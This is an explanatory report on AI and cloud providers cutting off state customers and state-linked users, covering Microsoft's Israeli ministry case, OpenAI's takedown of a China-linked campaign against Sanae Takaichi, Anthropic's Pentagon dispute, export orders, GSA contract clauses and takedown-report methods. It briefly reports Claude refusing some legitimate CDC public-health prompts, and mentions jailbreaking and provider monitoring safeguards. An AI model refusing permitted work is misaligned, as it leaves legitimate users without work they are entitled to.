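# When AI Providers Cut Off Governments and State-Linked Customers

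## What it means to cut off a state

Governments buy software, data storage and, increasingly, artificial intelligence from private companies. These companies set usage policies, which are rules on what customers may do with the service, and usually keep the technical ability to stop serving a customer who breaks them. Occasionally that customer is a ministry, an army unit or a person working undercover for a state. A *cut-off* is any decision to end or withhold access. The *provider* that makes or carries out the decision may be the company that makes the AI model or the company whose cloud service holds the model and the data.

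Cutting off a state can range from banning one person's account to disabling services for part of a defense ministry. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that the company banned an account it linked to an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement, who had asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. Five months earlier, on 25 September 2025, Microsoft's president told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit within Israel's Ministry of Defense. This followed press allegations that the Israeli military stored the phone calls of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's servers.

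Microsoft knew who its customer was, and it told the ministry about its decision and reviewed it with them. OpenAI had to work out who the user was from a login and a set of prompts.

### Who the customer is

A ministry that openly buys a service is a *state customer*. Microsoft (2025) had listed earlier that year what Israel's ministry bought from it, including software, the Azure cloud service and AI translation. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* calls this a "standard commercial relationship", so the ministry is bound by the same terms as any other customer. Those terms require human oversight and access controls, and they forbid uses that facilitate the mass surveillance of civilians.

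A *state-linked user* declares no tie to a government, so the provider has to infer one. Investigators call this judgement *attribution*, and it can be stronger or weaker. OpenAI linked the Takaichi account to an individual associated with law enforcement, but did not say that a police agency held the account. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) makes a weaker claim, linking a cluster of accounts to a country rather than to a police force. It describes accounts that "likely originated in China", whose users wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, which hide a user's location.

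State-owned companies fit neither description well. They buy under their own names and may never break a rule, yet a government could direct them or demand their data. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, addresses this worry. It bars organisations that are more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region such as China, wherever those organisations operate. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of private Chinese companies, because Anthropic argues that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services whatever their managers would prefer. Besides security, Anthropic cites distillation (the training of one model on another's outputs) and competition with American and allied technology companies, so the rule also protects its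 business.

### The forms a cut-off takes

An account ban closes one account, or a group of accounts that investigators think are connected. A provider can do this quickly, but the person behind the account can try to register another.

A cloud company can disable some of a customer's subscriptions and still serve that customer. Large customers hold many subscriptions, each a bundle of services, and Microsoft disabled "specified" ones held by Israel's defense ministry. The ministry remained a customer, and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company's cybersecurity work for Israel would continue.

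Providers that exclude customers by territory or ownership do so before those customers have an account. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes that OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China. Users there can get around this restriction with a VPN. Anthropic's ownership rule also takes into account where a customer's parent company is based. Anthropic said it introduced the rule because firms from restricted regions had kept using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated in other countries.

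A provider can also be willing to sell to a state but prohibit certain uses, leaving the state to decide whether to accept the model with those limits. The best-known example is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company refused to allow the use of its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and that the Department of Defense then named it a supply-chain risk, citing national security. This designation bars a supplier from certain government systems.

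Finally, the provider's own government may order a withdrawal. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive covering its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive required the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

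According to Bove, the administration imposed the controls because it feared that hostile actors could "jailbreak" the models, meaning talk them past their safeguards. Anthropic answered that the government had pointed to one narrow technique, and that other public models could find the same software flaws without it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced that the government had lifted the controls on 30 June. Four days earlier, the government had restored Mythos 5 to a chosen group, which Bove puts at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. So the order, though aimed at foreigners, seems to have also cut off some federal agencies from the model.

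### Conduct or status, choice or order

Cut-offs also differ in why the provider acted. A *conduct-based* cut-off responds to something the customer did with the service, while a *status-based* one depends on who the customer is, where it is, or who owns it. A rough test is whether the customer could have kept its access by behaving differently. Israel's ministry could have, but the Singapore office of a Shanghai company cannot unless its ownership changes.

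The two grounds require different evidence and lead to different mistakes. To judge conduct, a provider has to find out what happened inside a service it may have promised not to inspect. Smith says Microsoft read none of the ministry's content. It relied on its own financial statements, internal documents and messages. He thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information Microsoft could not access.

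To judge status, a provider has to know who its users are. Anthropic could not establish this quickly enough in June. By October it was asking some users for identity documents, and Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned* (2026) gathered complaints from people who said they lost their accounts after showing Russian ones. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) mentions a paying subscriber in New Zealand among them, but says Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the cause. If the users are right, Anthropic banned private individuals with no link to a state because of their passports.

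It matters just as much who made the decision. A provider that acts by its own choice owes the explanation, but when it obeys a legal order, the government owes it. Much government pressure falls between these two cases. Bove cites a Politico report that the administration had asked Anthropic to pull Fable voluntarily, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. A company that gives in to such a request has formally made its own choice. Anthropic's regional restrictions are also a mixed case, since the company attributes them to "legal, regulatory, and security risks."

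| Case | Who lost access, or did not get it | Ground | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI bans the account behind the Takaichi plan (reported February 2026) | State-linked user, China | Conduct | Provider |
| Microsoft disables subscriptions (September 2025) | State customer, Israel | Conduct | Provider |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon certain uses | State customer, United States | Conduct, but in prospect | Provider |
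| Anthropic adds its ownership rule (September 2025) | Companies under majority ownership from unsupported regions | Status | Provider |
| Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Foreign nationals under the order, all users in practice | Status | US government |
| Claude users report bans after showing Russian documents (October 2026) | Private users | Status, if the users are right | Unclear |

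Some of these cases fit their categories loosely. Anthropic objected to what the Pentagon wanted to be free to do, although the Pentagon had not broken a rule. Such an objection is harder to prove or disprove than one about a past act. The June order responded to an alleged weakness in the model rather than to anyone's conduct, and then set its limits by nationality. The Takaichi account could arguably go in two rows, since its user was probably also excluded by territory, though OpenAI presents the ban as a response to what the user tried to do. No case here combines conduct with a legal order, as a court ruling or a sanction against a named agency for misusing a model would.

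### How models reach users

Where a model runs determines what its provider can cut off. The simplest route is a chat account. The user types into a website or app, which sends the text to computers the provider controls and returns the answer. The provider can inspect both the text and the answer. OpenAI learned of the operation against Takaichi because the user pasted in the operation's plans and later asked for help polishing a status report.

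An API (application programming interface) connects a customer's own software to the provider's model, and the people using that software may never learn whose model it uses. Cutting off one API customer can therefore disable a whole product. OpenAI's report describes a romance scam in which an automated "receptionist" courted Indonesian men. To stop it, the company banned a cluster of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to search for internal tools, sales platforms and code-management systems that called Fable 5 or Mythos 5, because those could fail even at firms whose American staff posed no nationality problem.

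Many large organisations reach a model through a cloud platform rather than directly through its developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Anthropic's Claude alongside the storage and computing they rent out. Either the developer or the cloud company may then be able to stop the service, though they do not always act at the same time. When the government lifted its controls, Anthropic scheduled Fable 5's return to its own apps and developer platform for the next day, but promised to restore it on the three clouds only "as quickly as possible". A cloud company may also know less about its customers than a chatbot company does. Microsoft could tell how much storage the Israeli ministry used in the Netherlands, but not what the files contained, because it had promised not to open them.

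A customer that handles secret information may want a copy of the model installed inside its own network, perhaps on machines that are never connected to the internet. The developer then cannot see the customer's prompts. If the machines are isolated, the developer also cannot shut the model off remotely, and its only remaining leverage is the licence, updates and technical support.

A developer loses most of even that control when it publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. Anyone with the file and adequate hardware can run such an *open-weight model*, without an account that the developer could ban. The user behind the Takaichi plan claimed that teams in one Chinese province had experimented with two Chinese open-weight language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI could not confirm this, but the claim is not unusual, and the company had earlier caught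 other users in China trying to build monitoring tools on such models.

### What the evidence has to settle

A cut-off may not change what a state can do, because a customer that loses one provider can switch to another or to a model it runs itself, which is called *substitution*. Both opening cases give reason to doubt that a cut-off has much effect. OpenAI's model refused to help with the campaign against Takaichi, but the later status report suggested that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. In the Israeli case, the switch seems to have begun before the cut-off. According to the sources in Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, Unit 8200, the intelligence unit concerned, moved its data out of the Netherlands in early August, weeks before Microsoft announced that it had disabled the services, and planned to put it on Amazon's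 cloud. According to Straight Arrow's *Microsoft cuts off Israeli surveillance use of its tech*, an Israeli official told CNN that the military's operational capabilities had not suffered, but an official would be unlikely to say otherwise. None of this evidence measures delay, cost or lost quality, where an effect would most likely show.

Another question is whether a provider has the right to cut off a state. "We are a company", Smith wrote, and companies decide what they offer to whom. That is a fair answer for office software, but a weaker one for a product that helps a state spy or fight. An analysis in Lawfare argues that private "kill switches" over state surveillance bring new responsibilities. Having the right to decide also doesn't make a decision fair, which depends partly on whether the customer hears the reasons, sees the evidence and can appeal. Anthropic complained that the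 June letter gave no details of the government's concern, and said that a power to block models should rest on a transparent and fair process in law. Users who lose a Claude account after an identity check could ask Anthropic for something similar. Microsoft said it had found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's story but, as CBS News observed, did not explain what that evidence showed.

A state that is cut off can respond in ways that an ordinary customer cannot. The Pentagon responded to a refusal with a designation that can cost a supplier business. China's response looks slower and may matter more. Free Malaysia Today credits the absence of ChatGPT and its American rivals with spurring the growth of home-grown models from Alibaba and Baidu. Alibaba makes Qwen, one of the models that the user in the Takaichi case named.

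## What contracts permit and what a provider can switch off

A usage policy applies to a customer because the contract includes it, and a government with enough buying power can negotiate a different policy from the one the provider publishes on its website. Anthropic agreed to a different policy for Pentagon work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Defense Department, describes that policy as it stood in January 2026. The policy had fewer restrictions than the one for ordinary customers and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. It prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare throughout. The Pentagon used Claude through other companies' platforms, and it was those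 companies that agreed to the policy.

Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance covers civilians in general, whereas Anthropic's Pentagon policy, as the court summarises it, protects only Americans. An agency that stored the phone calls of millions of foreigners could therefore break a rule like Microsoft's without breaking Anthropic's.

### Looser terms for governments

By the time of the Pentagon dispute, providers had been relaxing their rules on military and government work for about two years. In January 2024 OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons. Later that year Anthropic began granting selected government agencies exceptions to its rules, mainly to analyze foreign intelligence. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons.

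These changes affected a provider's power to cut off customers differently. OpenAI gave up a ground for objection that it could have used against any customer. Anthropic's exceptions covered only the agencies it chose, so one customer could lose its account for something another had written permission to do. Google's pledge was a public statement about what the company would build. No customer had signed it, so dropping it changed no contract.

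Once a provider has agreed to a use, it can hardly call that use a breach later. If Anthropic disliked an offensive cyber operation that its Pentagon policy allowed, it would need some other way to stop, such as declining to renew the contract. Under the Pentagon's autumn 2025 demand that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses", the company could have objected only to illegal uses, and it would have had to argue with the government about what the law allowed.

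### Clauses that guard against a cut-off

Some governments have sought contracts that forbid providers to cut them off. The best-known example is Project Nimbus, under which Google and Amazon have supplied cloud services to the Israeli government since 2021. Press reports in October 2025, based on leaked documents, described terms that forbid both companies to suspend or restrict Israel's access, even when a use breaches their own terms of service. The contract is not public, and Google has maintained that the ministries using its cloud agree to follow its terms. If the reports are right and the contract covers Unit 8200, which planned to move its data from Microsoft to Amazon, then Amazon had already given up the right to restrict the unit's access as Microsoft did.

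The United States attempted something similar in public. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that other federal agencies buy from. On 6 March 2026, a week after President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, GSA released a draft clause for every contract that supplied AI. The draft is dated February, so GSA had probably started writing it before the president's order.

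GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an "irrevocable" licence to use the AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the duration of the contract. A provider could still have declined to renew, but it could not have withdrawn permission partway through because it disliked how an agency was using the model. The government, however, would have kept the right to suspend the system over performance issues, and the licence it gave the contractor to handle government data was expressly "revocable".

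A second provision in the draft barred the system from refusing to answer because of the provider's "discretionary policies", but did not require the provider to retrain the model or alter its weights to comply. That seems to cover the filters and instructions that a provider places around a model, but not the refusals that the model learned in training. Because providers train models to follow their policies, an agency would struggle to tell whether a refusal was caused by a policy or by the training.

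The draft also applied to "service providers," GSA's term for companies that operate or license the AI without being parties to the contract. Agencies often buy a model indirectly, from a reseller or a contractor that builds it into a larger product. The clause overrode the service provider's terms of service and made the contractor responsible for the provider's compliance. If a developer had cut off an agency for breaking its usage policy, the contractor would presumably have been in breach, even though it had not made the decision and might have been unable to reverse it.

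The rules on what a provider could look at drew less notice but were probably as important. GSA wanted "eyes off" handling, in which the provider's staff could review government data only when strictly necessary to run the service or respond to an incident, and the government could see a log of each review. The draft also prohibited providers from using government data to inform their strategy, operations "or other business decisions". Ending a customer's service is a business decision, so the draft, read plainly, would have made it risky for a provider to act on misuse it found in an agency's prompts, even if it had seen those prompts legitimately.

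After contractors objected to the March draft, GSA published a revised clause on 17 June that dropped both the right to any lawful use and the ban on policy-based refusals (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) quotes the new licence, which was still "irrevocable" but "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order. The licence also covered only the features that the provider sold commercially.

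The dispute therefore shifts to how an agency describes the work. Under the June wording, a contract for "analytical support" might carry a right to use the model for surveillance, while one for summarising public comments would not. For this reason, Venable, a law firm that advises contractors, tells AI companies to watch how broad each contract is. The June draft also made details harder to negotiate. Under the March version, the two sides could have revised several paragraphs by agreement when an agency placed an order, but Pullin and colleagues note that the June draft required the contracting officer's written authorisation for any adjustment.

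GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), the notice that accompanied the June draft, left open whether the agency would next issue a formal rule or a "deviation", a change to its purchasing policy that it can make at once. GSA chose a deviation. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contracting officers could use the final clause from the end of September, before its official start on 19 October, and could choose to add it to existing contracts. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (Wiley, 2026) reports that GSA planned to put the clause into its largest family of contracts on 6 November. A formal rulemaking is to follow, with no dates yet. Until then, the clause remains policy unless GSA rescinds it.

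The final clause still takes precedence over a provider's conflicting terms of service. It also strengthens the government's power to suspend a model. The June draft let an agency suspend one until the contractor fixed a performance problem, and the final clause lets an agency suspend one "at any time". Will does not report that the final clause restored the right to any lawful use, and she does not say whether the licence is still irrevocable. The March draft, which drew most of the attention, is therefore not the rule that federal contractors now work under.

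The Pentagon has its own policy, so GSA's retreat doesn't help a company that wants to keep limits on military work. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" provision in every contract for AI services.

### What the provider can see and stop

Contract terms determine whether the provider or the customer would be in the right after a cut-off, but not whether the provider is able to cut off access or would find out about a reason to do so.

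| How the customer gets the model | What the provider can see | What it can stop at once | What it can withhold later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat account or API | Prompts and answers | One answer, one account or a whole API customer | Newer models |
| Rented cloud computing for the customer's own software | Billing records and basic technical data | Some or all of the customer's services | Renewal and extra capacity |
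| Claude installed in US defence networks | No prompts | Nothing, on the evidence in the court record | Replacement models and renewal |
| Published weights that the customer runs itself | Nothing | Nothing | Future releases |

#### Models on the provider's own service

A provider that hosts its own model can block a single answer without banning the customer's account. The commercial version of Claude, for example, has safeguards that monitor for harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. No official has to decide on each block, and the customer may get no notice or explanation that it could challenge.

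This kind of blocking also affects legitimate users. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which was using the general commercial model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing to suggest that Anthropic had intended this or that the agency was unhappy with how the company resolved it. Such refusals could happen because a question about a dangerous pathogen looks much the same whether it comes from a public health laboratory or from someone with worse intentions. The episode gives some support to the complaint behind GSA's March draft that a rule written for the public can get in the way of a legitimate agency. It also shows that a provider can fix such a problem by giving the agency a suitable version of the model while keeping its policies.

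#### Cloud companies

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what companies that rent out computing power could learn about customers without opening their files. At a minimum, these providers have billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues expect that providers could use this information to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much computing power the job uses. Providers cannot currently verify details such as what data went into the training without direct access to the customer's code and data.

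That is a serious limit when the cut-off is over surveillance. A cloud company could tell from the records that a ministry was running a speech model over a very large store of data, but not whose speech it was. In Microsoft's case, a newspaper's sources supplied that information.

The same paper argues that governments should use the cloud companies' position, and it proposes four roles for the companies: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do and, in some cases, enforcing the rules. To enforce them, a company might refuse computing power to a developer without a required licence, or disable a system that was behaving like a computer worm. Heim and colleagues compare this with airlines, which check passengers' identities and deny some of them boarding, and with banks, which must act to stop illicit flows of money.

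The airline comparison is sensible for private customers but doesn't carry over well to states. An airline that turns a passenger away is applying a government's rule, whereas a cloud company that cut off another country's defence ministry might be acting without any government's rule, or on the orders of a rival government. The paper is about firms that build advanced AI, and its definition of a compute provider excludes ready-made models sold as a service. It does recognise the international difficulty, arguing that oversight has to be multilateral or AI work will move to places with less of it, and that the scheme could affect American companies' ability to sell to public-sector customers abroad. A foreign government has little reason to put its systems on a cloud that another country also uses to enforce its rules.

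Contract rules may limit what a provider can learn even from its billing records. GSA's final clause defines "government usage context", which Will describes as information that exists because the government used the AI and that reveals how the government works or supports inferences about its nonpublic activities. The March draft had already counted technical records as government data when they contained such context. If a provider used its own business records to investigate an American agency, as Microsoft did with the Israeli ministry, the agency could plausibly object.

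#### Copies inside defence networks

The August 2026 order in Anthropic's case gives the most detailed public account of a model that its developer cannot access once it is delivered. The Pentagon has used a dedicated version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. Anthropic provides the model to the department or to one of its main contractors. After that, the copy does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" it or see what officials type.

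Claude Gov has a monitoring safeguard that scores prompts for risk and records the scores, but it cannot intervene or change how the model behaves. Anthropic cannot read the scores. If a customer misused Claude Gov, some evidence might therefore exist, but that customer would hold it and have little reason to share it.

Updates give Anthropic no back door either. To change Claude, the company must train a new model that completely replaces the old one, whereas an office program can receive a patch overnight. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model before officials can use it, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises those tests. The company can decline to supply the next version. Because the field moves fast, an ageing model would put the customer at a real disadvantage over time, but the refusal would not interrupt an operation already under way.

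The court therefore described the usage policy for defence work as "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means. If Anthropic learned of a breach, it could complain, go to court or stop supplying new models. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, objected that an Anthropic executive, in a remark to a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. He also said that Anthropic had wanted the department to telephone for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Michael offered both as evidence that the company wanted a say in operations. But conversations with vendors and requests from the customer are also about the only ways a supplier that cannot see the prompts could find out how its model was being used.

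These findings rest largely on a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, whose employer wanted the court to believe that it had no control. No independent expert inspected the systems. But the Pentagon, which runs them and had every reason to contradict him, produced no evidence that he was wrong. That is decent evidence for his account, though not as good as an inspection. Michael had told the court on 17 March that Anthropic was likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his second declaration a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. The government also relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing in its own argument.

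The findings also concern only Anthropic. Claude reached the Pentagon through partner platforms, and whoever operates the computers can presumably still turn them off. A government worried about a cut-off has to consider both the company that runs the computers and the company that trained the model.

#### Models with published weights

A government can run an open-weight model on its own hardware without involving the developer. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that this is the most secure position for a state, because a vendor cannot take the model away by changing its policy. This is plainly right about control over a copy the state already holds. But the paper is an argument rather than a study of governments that made the switch, and it overstates how distinctive open weights are, since the developer of Claude, a closed model, cannot switch off the Pentagon's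 copy either.

With open weights, a government needs neither a contract with the developer nor the developer's consent to each new installation. But the developer can stop publishing weights, so the government may not get a better model next year. A government also needs chips, electricity and engineers to run the model, and if it rents those from a cloud company, that company can cut it off.

American agencies face a further restriction. Under GSA's final clause, contractors must pass the rules on foreign control down to suppliers of models released with weights alone, such as the DeepSeek and Qwen models that the user in the Takaichi case named. Contractors need not do so for fully open models, whose makers also publish their code and training data.

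### How often providers enforce their terms

None of these documents shows how often a provider enforces its terms. If a company has cut off very few governments, its government customers may be complying, or it may be unable to see what they do, or it may have seen violations and not acted. The policy text would be the same in each case. Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance already applied to the Israeli ministry, but it had no visible effect until a newspaper reported on the stored calls.

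It is even harder to establish whether providers enforce their terms evenly. Doing so requires comparing two customers who did the same thing under the same terms, and negotiated policies make such pairs rare. If an intelligence agency has a written exception and a private company does not, the two can make identical requests, and a provider that bans only the company has followed both contracts. Government contracts are often confidential, so an outsider may see only that the company lost its account and the agency kept it.

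Better evidence would have to include the reviews that ended in no action. A provider could publish how many complaints it received about government customers, how many it investigated and what it decided, without naming anyone. The information companies do publish is mostly about banned accounts, and it comes from services where they can read the prompts.

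## What the companies' takedown reports show

When OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Microsoft closes the accounts of a spy, a hacker or a propagandist, it sometimes publishes a takedown report. These reports are the fullest public record of how providers treat state-linked users. A typical report assigns the operation a nickname, gives the users' probable location, describes what they asked the model to do and estimates how many people they reached.

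### The record since 2024

OpenAI and Microsoft made the first such disclosure in February 2024, when they announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five state-affiliated hacking groups. Two were from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. The groups had mostly wanted ordinary help, such as translating documents and finding errors in code. Three months later, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) reported that the company had caught five influence operations, which try to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. OpenAI said its services had not significantly enlarged their audiences.

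Google reported in January 2025 that government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini model, with Iranian groups using it most. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes ten cases. Four probably came from China, and the rest include a scam from Cambodia, comment spam from the Philippines and influence attempts with possible links to Russia and Iran. By October 2025 OpenAI had reported more than 40 networks, including criminal ones.

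State hackers have become more ambitious since the first disclosure. *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) describes a global espionage campaign that used Claude to automate large parts of its hacking and broke into a small number of organisations. In September 2026 Anthropic exposed a group whose methods matched those of Midnight Blizzard, which Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group had targeted more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026).

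The 2026 reports allow a rough count of influence operations by origin. The OpenAI column covers four reports, and the Anthropic column covers *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

| Origin | OpenAI, February to October 2026 | Anthropic, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4 | 2 |
| China | 3 | 0 |
| Iran | 1 | 1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 0 | 1 |
| Private firms, local political operators, an exile movement, or several countries at once | 1 | 5 |

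This table is not a reliable ranking of governments, because the two companies may sort similar work under different headings. Anthropic's report lists no Chinese influence operations but describes four Chinese surveillance operations, and some of OpenAI's Chinese influence cases also involved watching or harassing dissidents. Anthropic also says it picked its "most notable and novel" cases rather than typical ones, so the numbers partly reflect what its staff found interesting.

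### How a provider finds a state-linked user

Investigations often start when the provider's own systems flag suspicious prompts, but some start with a tip. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, alerted Anthropic to a Russian speaker in the Central African Republic who was using Claude to write material for a local radio station. Meta, which owns Facebook, pointed OpenAI to "No Bell", an account that wrote pro-Russian articles for African news sites. OpenAI told Anthropic about repeat offenders on its own service, which led Anthropic to someone producing tweets in batches of 50 to praise a Kenyan minister.

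Investigators then examine the account and its prompts. In a case OpenAI calls "Silver Lining Playbook", users who wrote to American officials and policy analysts claimed to work for a consulting firm in Hong Kong. But they prompted in Simplified Chinese, whereas Hong Kong typically uses Traditional Chinese, and they were mostly active during business hours in mainland China. The "No Bell" user sometimes pasted in instructions in Russian and attributed them to a manager.

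None of these clues is strong evidence alone, since many people outside mainland China write Simplified Chinese and many people use VPNs for legitimate reasons. Stronger evidence usually comes from users' carelessness. For example, Iranian propagandists who had registered with foreign phone numbers later told Claude their locations, employers and jobs. They also had it produce documents with their institution's name in the footer.

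Investigators then search the internet for sentences their model wrote, to find out what happened to the text. They have to search because, Anthropic says, an AI company may see an operation while its members are still planning it but loses sight of it once it goes live. Anthropic found a post on Sputnik Africa's X account that matched Claude's output exactly. OpenAI found a "No Bell" article on a Ghanaian website where someone had deleted the dashes, presumably to make the text look less like a chatbot's, and left a garbled sentence.

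This matching avoids a problem that critics raised early on. In Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, Naushad UzZaman of the company Blackbird.AI objected that no reliable tool exists for recognising AI-written text and that existing ones produce many false alarms. That is a difficulty for a social media site looking at an anonymous post, but a provider has a record of what its own model wrote and can search posts for the same words. A match shows that text got from an account to a post, but not who put it there.

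When attributing activity, OpenAI writes that accounts "likely" or "very likely" originated in a country, while Anthropic often grades its judgements as low, medium or high confidence. Anthropic had high confidence in linking a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood to officials of the United Arab Emirates. It had medium confidence that a contractor with government clients ran one Chinese monitoring operation, and only low confidence that the person who tried to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria was a contractor rather than a Chinese state security officer. Neither company's report gives percentages for these terms, so readers can't tell how often a "likely" attribution should turn out wrong.

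Linking users to a government also takes several inferences, each of which needs its own evidence. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI infers that one group of users was in China, that they probably belonged to a social media team at a private technology company, and that this company worked for provincial governments. If the users did not work for that company, its government work would no longer link them to a government, but the evidence that they were in China would be unaffected.

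Most reports cover the ban itself in a sentence or two. OpenAI usually says it banned "a cluster" or "a set" of accounts without giving a number. Anthropic is more often specific and sometimes gives its grounds. It banned 16 accounts run by two Iranian surveillance units on the basis of both conduct (what they did) and status (using Claude from an unsupported region). The company then builds automatic detection around the group's habits to recognise the same people under new names.

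Finally, the provider may pass on what it learned. Anthropic shares web addresses, account names and similar indicators with other companies and, where it judges this appropriate, with the authorities. A provider may also publish its findings, but it can ban an account without telling the public.

### The plan against Sanae Takaichi

The most informative example of these steps is a case OpenAI published in February 2026, about a user linked to Chinese law enforcement. The user asked ChatGPT for help against Takaichi in mid-October 2025, after she had publicly criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of China.

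The plan had six parts. The operators would post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi. They would attack her position on immigration, using fake email accounts to send Japanese politicians complaints that seemed to come from foreign residents. They would stir up discontent over the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings and encourage anger about American tariffs, to draw attention away from relations with China. They would also spread cheerful comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

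ChatGPT refused to advise on any of this. At the end of October, the user returned with a status report on the campaign and asked the model to polish it. The report covered five of the six original themes, leaving out Inner Mongolia, and claimed that the operation had asked Japanese influencers for support.

A status report written for a superior is weak evidence that the activity it describes took place, so OpenAI looked for traces of that activity online. One hashtag in the report translates as "right-wing symbiont". Investigators found it in a small number of posts on X, Blogspot and the art-sharing site Pixiv from late October, alongside memes about Takaichi's supposed far-right connections. In November a similar hashtag appeared in more natural Japanese. One YouTube channel, created on 27 October, had posted the same video under both hashtags, as if the operators had corrected their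 mistake. OpenAI's models do not seem to have generated any of this material.

Hardly anyone saw the campaign. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, no version of the YouTube video had more than four, and the tweets typically had no likes or replies. OpenAI probably missed some of the activity, since the user said platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's social media profiles within days.

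The same user described a much bigger effort, whose staff included 300 operators in one province. The user said the staff had experimented with YOLOv8, a model that recognises objects in images, and with the two Chinese language models. One update reported more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or under 0.3 percent, drew more than 300 shares or comments. This figure is easier to believe than the user's boasts, because people writing to their superiors have reason to exaggerate success.

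View counts are a poor guide to the harm done by campaigns against individuals, because such a campaign needs to reach only one person to do harm. According to the user, operators had spread a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for the dissident Jie Lijian. Voice of America had reported such a rumour in 2023. The user also claimed to have provoked another critic, Hui Bo, into angry replies on X and then reported those replies by the thousand. When OpenAI checked in late November 2025, X had restricted Hui's account, and a search for his name brought up impostors. OpenAI could not confirm what had caused the restriction.

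OpenAI got the information in the status report only because it had not banned the user after the refusal in mid-October, two weeks earlier. It does not say whether it was already watching the user. A provider that discovers a state-linked user must therefore weigh ending the activity now against learning who else is involved, as police often do.

### Audience size and the Breakout Scale

The same February report contains a small natural experiment. OpenAI had banned accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers, and named this operation "Fish Food". A user once generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and investigators found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most-seen tweet had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least-seen had 57 views and came from an account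 with 827 followers.

OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI to write the tweets. The comparison is good because all six tweets came from the same model and the same request, but six is a small sample, the wording differed, and nobody assigned the tweets to accounts at random. Follower counts also don't explain the whole gap. The larger account had about 700 times as many followers as the smaller one but more than 2,600 times as many views, so something else helped, such as more active followers or X's recommendation system.

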